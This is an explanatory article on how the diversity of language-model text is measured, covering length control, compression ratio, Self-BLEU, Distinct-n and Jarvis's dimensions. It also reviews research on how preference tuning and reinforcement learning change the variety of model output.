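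To control for length, the researchers then cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article. The shortened articles had a compression ratio of 2.268, down from 2.615, and were more varied than any model's summaries. Llama 2 rose from 2.543 to 2.96 and replaced StableLM as the most repetitive model, while StableLM fell from 2.724 to 2.393. GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableBeluga ended up within 0.001 of one another. Llama 2 was the only model whose ratio rose, perhaps because its summaries often start the same way and the shortened versions keep little besides the start.

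A larger reversal occurred in collections of instructions for training chatbots. When the researchers cut each collection to the same number of instructions and the same length, Open Assistant rose from third most varied of five to first, and Dolly fell from first to third. People wrote both collections.

Length does not distort a comparison when the texts are already about equally long. In one study, people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, and the average text in each group had between 370 and 375 words. The compression ratio was 2.901 for people writing alone, 2.940 with GPT-3 and 3.064 with the tuned model, so the texts written with the tuned model were the most repetitive.

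The paper describes the limits of truncation. If a new model's output is shorter than any before it, researchers have to cut and score every other model's text again. They can't do this if nobody published the outputs, so truncation is poorly suited to leaderboards.

### A combination of scores

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends reporting three scores together, because they correlate only weakly or moderately with one another. The first is the compression ratio. The second, self-repetition, counts how often a text's four-word runs appear in the model's other texts, takes the logarithm and averages over the texts. The third, Self-BLEU, applies the BLEU overlap score to every pair of outputs. The researchers also computed the compression ratio on part-of-speech tags, where each word is replaced by its grammatical category. This version separated human from model summaries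 more often than any other score.

The paper requires the average text length to be reported with all of these scores, because they also depend on length. Under its guidance, scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable. Self-repetition, for example, was 4.276 for the first three sentences of the articles and 6.216 for the whole articles, since a longer text has more four-word runs that could appear elsewhere.

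Self-BLEU correlates only weakly with length, but it also distinguishes poorly between text sources. It was 0.003 or less for seven of the nine sources, and 0.036 and 0.047 for the other two, Mistral and StableBeluga. On the shortened summaries, no source scored above 0.001. Self-BLEU is also slow, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. The researchers estimated that computing the pairwise scores for about 50,000 instructions would take 48 to 800 hours.

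They published their code as a Python package, *diversity*, which computes all the scores for a list of texts in one call. An accompanying website highlights the phrases and grammatical patterns that recur across a set of documents. This may be more useful than another score, because a ratio can't show which phrases a model overuses.

The table lists what each method keeps constant and what it gives up, along with the three methods from earlier sections.

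| Method | What it holds fixed | What it discards or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Words per text | Everything after the cut |
| Expectation-adjusted Distinct | Only an assumed vocabulary size | Real word frequencies, since it treats all words as equally likely |
| Penalty-adjusted TTR | A target length | The difference between a varied text and one of the right length |
| Compression ratio | How far back the compressor looks | Matches farther apart, and any record of which phrases recur |
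| Self-repetition and Self-BLEU | The comparison of one text with the others | Repetition within a text |
| MATTR | Window size | Repeats farther apart than the window |
| HD-D | Sample size | Word order |
| Sampling 40,000 n-grams | N-grams per pool | Most repetition within a single output |

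## What the ratios miss: quality, meaning and the unit compared

Even if a researcher controls perfectly for length, an n-gram ratio can rank nonsense above good prose or count five versions of one answer as five answers. Matching the samples more carefully doesn't fix these problems, because the ratio measures only how much the wording repeats, not its quality or meaning.

### Nonsense scores well

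The untrained model in Guo and colleagues' benchmark scored extremely high by producing random tokens. Milder nonsense is a bigger problem in practice, because developers often raise the temperature to get more variety. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) shows five endings that a model wrote at each of three temperatures for a short story about a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25, four of the five were "It was a fire." At 1.1, all five were different, but one was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

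Together, the five endings have a TTR of 0.35 at temperature 0.25, 0.54 at 0.8 and 0.63 at 1.1. The set at 1.1 is also the longest, with 38 words against 26 and 28 for the others, and its length should have lowered its ratio.

People also find it hard to separate quality from variety. In a pilot, raters gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written. Tevet and Berant therefore had raters judge the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity.

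One remedy is to require a minimum quality. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, search for sets of standing instructions that make a model answer in different ways. They accept an instruction only if its answers pass a quality threshold, because incoherent answers also differ a lot from other answers. On a five-point scale, their method raised diversity, as judged by a language model, from 1.92 to 3.43, but quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30 despite the threshold. Reporting only diversity would have hidden this drop.

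When a program can check the answers, researchers can also measure diversity among only the correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The tuned models' answers varied less than the untuned model's. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of this loss of variety remained when they counted only correct answers. On two sets of programming exercises, the figures were 38% and under 10%, so nearly all the variety lost in the second set came from wrong programs. The same filter would work for an n-gram ratio.

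### Different words for the same answer

Tevet and Berant built a test in which they knew in advance which sets of responses had varied content. Each crowdworker wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times, changing the words but keeping the meaning. The researchers collected 100 sets of each kind for each of three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word prompt from a film script.

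One of their examples is the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The varied set of replies includes "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?", while the rephrased set has five ways of saying "not much". Unique-n, averaged over sequences of one to three words, is 0.96 for the varied set and 0.91 for the rephrased one. That gap of about 0.05 is not much larger than the 0.034 difference that a single capital letter made in the ferry passage.

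In another test, models wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperature settings between 0.2 and 1.2. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the known setting, which is the temperature in this test and the kind of set (varied or rephrased) in the other. Distinct-n here is an average over runs of one to five words. Sentence-BERT is a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning.

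| | Story endings | Replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature: Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Temperature: Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Temperature: human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Content: Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Content: Sentence-BERT | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Content: human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Human raters took the same tests as the automatic measures, so the table shows how well the raters and each measure recover a known difference, not how closely Distinct-n agrees with the raters.

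Distinct-n tracked temperature better than human ratings did, but it was much worse at tracking differences in content. With the best possible cutoff, it sorted 67% of the reply sets correctly by content, compared with 81% for human ratings and 50% for guessing. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and has little effect on its content.

The content test is deliberately difficult for n-gram counts, because workers had to vary their wording in both kinds of set. Outside the test, as Tevet and Berant note, texts that differ in content nearly always differ in wording too. A very low score for several answers to one prompt means that they share much of their wording, which is therefore good evidence that the model is repeating itself. A high score is much weaker evidence that the answers differ in content.

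Later papers have sometimes overstated this study's findings. Kirk and colleagues write that it showed that all their measures, including distinct n-grams, align well with human evaluations of diversity. The study's temperature results support that claim, but its correlations of 0.33 to 0.57 on content do not.

Chen and colleagues studied agents writing research proposals and used their n-gram score only as a sanity check. Five experts compared pairs of proposal sets, and the three measures based on meaning matched the experts' judgments in 81 to 87% of cases. The measure that agreed with them most often estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. It gave 8.08 for groups of junior researchers and 4.65 for teams of experts from different fields.

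### Conversations that keep adding words

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines the same split over conversations of 1,000 rounds. In each conversation, three copies of a model talked to each other with no topic, goal or assigned roles. The copies spoke in random order, and each could draw on recent messages and a searchable memory of older ones. Five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each held three of these conversations.

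The researchers cut each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and converted each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the cosine distance between blocks, which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 1 for unrelated texts. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.192 away from the first ten. Conversations that started separately also stayed close to one another, while the number of different words kept rising in all of them.

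A distance of 0.192 means little without a comparison, so the researchers matched conversations between models with Reddit discussions on the same topics and with the same number of tokens. The Reddit discussions moved 0.140 further from their starting point than the model conversations did (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.160). This comparison measures only meaning, so it can't show whether people also used a more varied vocabulary.

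The finding about vocabulary is weaker than the finding about meaning. Kong and colleagues define lexical diversity as the number of different words used so far, which can never fall. By the Herdan-Heaps law, this count would rise in almost any long text, even one that kept returning to a single subject. A type-token ratio computed on blocks of equal length could have fallen, so it would have been a fairer test of whether the wording stayed varied. The finding that meanings converge doesn't depend on the word count.

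None of 13 methods for restoring variety, such as changing the prompts, mixing models from different companies and adding more participants, worked reliably. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary count about 36-fold for the model Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini, while the distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 for GPT-4-mini. At a temperature of 2 the text is probably close to random words, and a program that represents meaning may place one stretch of gibberish very near another.

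Measures of meaning can also score bad text as diverse. Training a model to be diverse was the only intervention that significantly increased the distance between conversations. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that each conversation had degenerated into repeated, often nonsensical phrases that differed from run to run.

### Jarvis's dimensions of lexical diversity

Even as a description of words alone, a ratio is incomplete. Scott Jarvis, a linguist at Northern Arizona University, argues that the share of repeated words is one of several properties that affect how varied a text seems to a reader. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, list seven of them:

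| Dimension | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Volume | The length of the text |
| Abundance | The number of different words |
| Variety–repetition | The share of words that are new or repeated, which the TTR measures |
| Evenness | How equally the text uses its different words |
| Dispersion | How far apart the repeats of a word fall |
| Disparity | How different the words are from one another in meaning |
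| Specialness | Particular words that make a text seem more varied |

Texts with the same TTR can differ in evenness, which is how equally their tokens are spread across their types. The ferry passage has a TTR of 0.65, and so does a 20-word passage that uses one word eight times and twelve others once each. A common index of evenness divides Shannon's entropy, which is highest when every word is equally frequent, by the highest value possible for that number of types. The index is 0.94 for the ferry passage and 0.84 for the other.

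Dispersion matters because shuffling a text doesn't change its TTR. If a writer uses *harbour* twice in 200 words, the ratio is the same whether the two uses are three words apart or 150, though a reader is much more likely to notice the close pair. Disparity covers the opposite case, in which a writer repeats a meaning but not a word, for example by writing *big*, then *large*, then *huge*.

Some length-controlled measures already capture part of this. HD-D with a small sample mostly reflects evenness, as Bestgen's work on sample size showed, and MATTR drops when words repeat within the same window, but neither accounts for synonyms.

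### Four ChatGPT models and 240 writers

Kendro and colleagues measured every dimension except specialness in essays by people and by ChatGPT. They recruited 240 people online, half of them native speakers of English. Each half had 30 people at each of four levels of education, from high school to a doctorate. Everyone wrote at least 250 words on whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge, a question from a past English-language exam. Four ChatGPT models answered the same question 30 times each.

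The table gives group averages. The third row is the second divided by the first, which is close to a plain TTR. The paper reports MATTR as the number of different words in 50, and the table converts it to a ratio. The last row is an index of how often a word recurs within 20 words, so a lower figure means more diversity.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.0 | GPT-4.5 | o4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
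| Words | 273 | 468 | 543 | 350 | 501 |
| Different words | 131 | 213 | 263 | 207 | 313 |
| Different words ÷ words | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| MATTR, 50 words | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Evenness | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Repeats within 20 words | 16.4 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The essays differ a lot in length, which distorts the plain ratio. By that ratio, GPT-3.5's essays are slightly less varied than people's, and GPT-4.0's are about the same. By MATTR, which uses the same 50-word window for every essay, both models' essays are clearly more varied than people's. The two newer models are further from people than the two older ones.

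As a group, the models scored as more diverse than people on all six measures, though the difference in disparity was small (1.04 against 1.03). Kendro and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart without using volume and abundance, which depend on length. It sorted 97% of 72 test essays correctly. They treat the other four measures as independent of length, citing Bestgen, who tested MATTR but not the other three. Evenness usually falls as a text gets longer, so the ChatGPT essays' greater length probably lowered their evenness scores, which were still higher than those of the human essays.

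The human writers were much harder to tell apart. A classifier correctly guessed whether a writer was a native speaker 44% of the time, against 50% by chance, and the writer's level of education 26% of the time, against 25% by chance. If these measures reflected vocabulary size, people with doctorates should differ somewhat from people with only a high-school education. The question may have been too general to reveal a difference, and the participants received a flat fee, which gave them a reason to finish quickly.

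All six measures score each text separately, so the result doesn't conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that models' stories are less varied than human ones when scored as a pool.

The newest ChatGPT model in the study dates from early 2025. The closest comparison for 2026 models is in *SlopBench*, where every model's emails scored higher than the human ones on MTLD at roughly similar lengths. An earlier pilot, *Lexical diversity in human- and LLM-generated text*, included Claude and Bard and also reported differences from human writers on the same six dimensions. The evidence that recent models repeat words less than people do within a single text is fairly consistent, but most of it comes from short essays and emails.

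### What counts as a type

Kendro and colleagues counted dictionary forms, while studies of language models usually count spelling forms. Switching to dictionary forms lowers some scores much more than others. Take two invented sentences of 13 words:

> She sings as they sang, and he will sing the song she sang.
>
> The old man rowed the small boat past the quiet island at dawn.

Counted by spelling, the singing sentence and the rowing sentence each have 11 types and a TTR of 0.85. Counting by dictionary form makes *sings*, *sang* and *sing* one type, so the singing sentence drops to 9 types and a TTR of 0.69, while the rowing sentence stays at 0.85. Uncorrected misspellings raise the TTR because each one counts as a new type, so writers who spell badly get higher scores.

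The language of a text has a similar effect. "The cat, the house and the dogs" has 5 types in 7 words, a TTR of 0.71. The French version, "le chat, la maison et les chiens", has 7 types and a TTR of 1, because French has several forms of *the*. Counting dictionary forms instead lowers the French TTR to 0.71. For the benchmark's translation task, Guo and colleagues plot scores for the French source sentences beside those for the English translations, and warn that the syntactic and semantic scores of the two may not be comparable. The same caution applies to Unique-n.

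Formatting matters more for model output than for human writing, since chatbots often answer in lists. If the ferry passage were a list of four items and the program counted each bullet as a token, it would have 24 tokens and 14 types, and its TTR would fall from 0.65 to 0.58 without any change in the words. Kendro and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking ChatGPT for prose. Models that write out their reasoning before answering raise a related problem, so Karouzos and colleagues deleted the reasoning before they computed any score.

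Diversity is even harder to measure in computer code, because renaming one variable throughout a program changes a large share of its n-grams without changing what it does. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compared the structure of the code, ignoring names and layout.

### Does preference tuning reduce lexical diversity?

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF lowers diversity, including lexical diversity. Guo and colleagues found that tuning on human preferences raises lexical diversity, and they attribute the disagreement to the different tasks. The two studies also differ in several other ways, and Karouzos and colleagues' work on Olmo 3 differs from both.

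| | Kirk and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Karouzos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries of Reddit posts | Stories | 15 tasks |
| Outputs | 16 for each of 500 prompts | 1 for each of 10,000 prompts | 16 per prompt, usually 500 prompts |
| Lexical measure | Expectation-adjusted Distinct (EAD), one to five words | Unique-n on 40,000 n-grams, one to three words | EAD, one to five words |
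| Temperature | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lexical result | Large fall per input, small fall across inputs | Rise across inputs | Steady or rising per input |

Much of the conflict comes from the unit of comparison. Kirk and colleagues report a large fall in per-input diversity but only a small fall in across-input diversity, which is what the benchmark measures. The remaining disagreement, between a small fall and a rise, could easily come from differences in task or temperature.

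The training method is another possible explanation. Kirk and colleagues used a form of RLHF that trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to write answers that the separate model scores highly. Olmo's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate model.

To find the cause of the fall in diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each post from the model that had only learned from examples and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Across posts, these picks were at least as varied as that model's ordinary summaries. Choosing what people are likely to prefer therefore doesn't narrow the wording by itself, so the fall probably comes from the reinforcement learning stage. The researchers also strengthened the penalty for drifting from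 the starting model, which should have preserved variety, but per-input diversity dropped further.

Length might account for part of the fall, because EAD hardly corrects for it in a set of 16 short summaries. If RLHF made the summaries 50% longer, the unigram ratio would fall by about 9% from length alone, assuming vocabulary grew with length at the rate it did for Mann's freshmen. Kirk and colleagues noticed the problem on a second task, instruction following, where they saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suggest that their measures suit short outputs and note that RLHF models tend to write longer ones. The summaries also became more alike in meaning, by a measure that doesn't count words, so the loss of variety among summaries of a single post is probably real, even if it's uncertain how much the variety of words fell.

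Karouzos and colleagues could track the change stage by stage because Olmo 3's developers released the model at every step. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through DPO and, finally, reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. The table shows the change in per-input diversity of meaning at each stage, as a share of the untuned model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

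| | Learning from examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The two versions went through the same three kinds of training but lost their variety at different points, so the training data seems to matter as much as the method. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from the Think version's first stage and had to recover from it. A third set of models skipped the first two stages and was trained only with reinforcement learning. These models kept 93% of the untuned model's diversity but were much less accurate, scoring about 50 to 61% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

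Karouzos and colleagues present the 62% loss as a challenge to the benchmark, in which learning from examples hardly changed diversity, but both findings could be right. The benchmark measured across-input diversity, which can stay steady while per-input diversity falls sharply.

On stories, where EAD more than tripled, the measure of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned model's stories more than 97% of the time. The last stage, reinforcement learning, went against the lexical trend and lowered EAD on nearly all tasks. Kirk and colleagues also found a fall after reinforcement learning, although with a different kind of reward, while the benchmark's rise came from DPO. All three results could be explained if DPO makes wording more varied and reinforcement learning makes it less so, but nobody has compared the two on the same task with length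 held equal. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also finds that supervised and reward-based tuning affect diversity differently, and that the effect depends on whether one measures the model's predictions for each token or its finished outputs.

The loss of variety in meaning has a practical drawback that a lexical score would not have predicted. People sometimes sample 16 answers to a problem and take the most common one, which helps only if the answers differ. On the school mathematics problems, this method raised the untuned model's accuracy by 24% and the Think model's by 0.4%.
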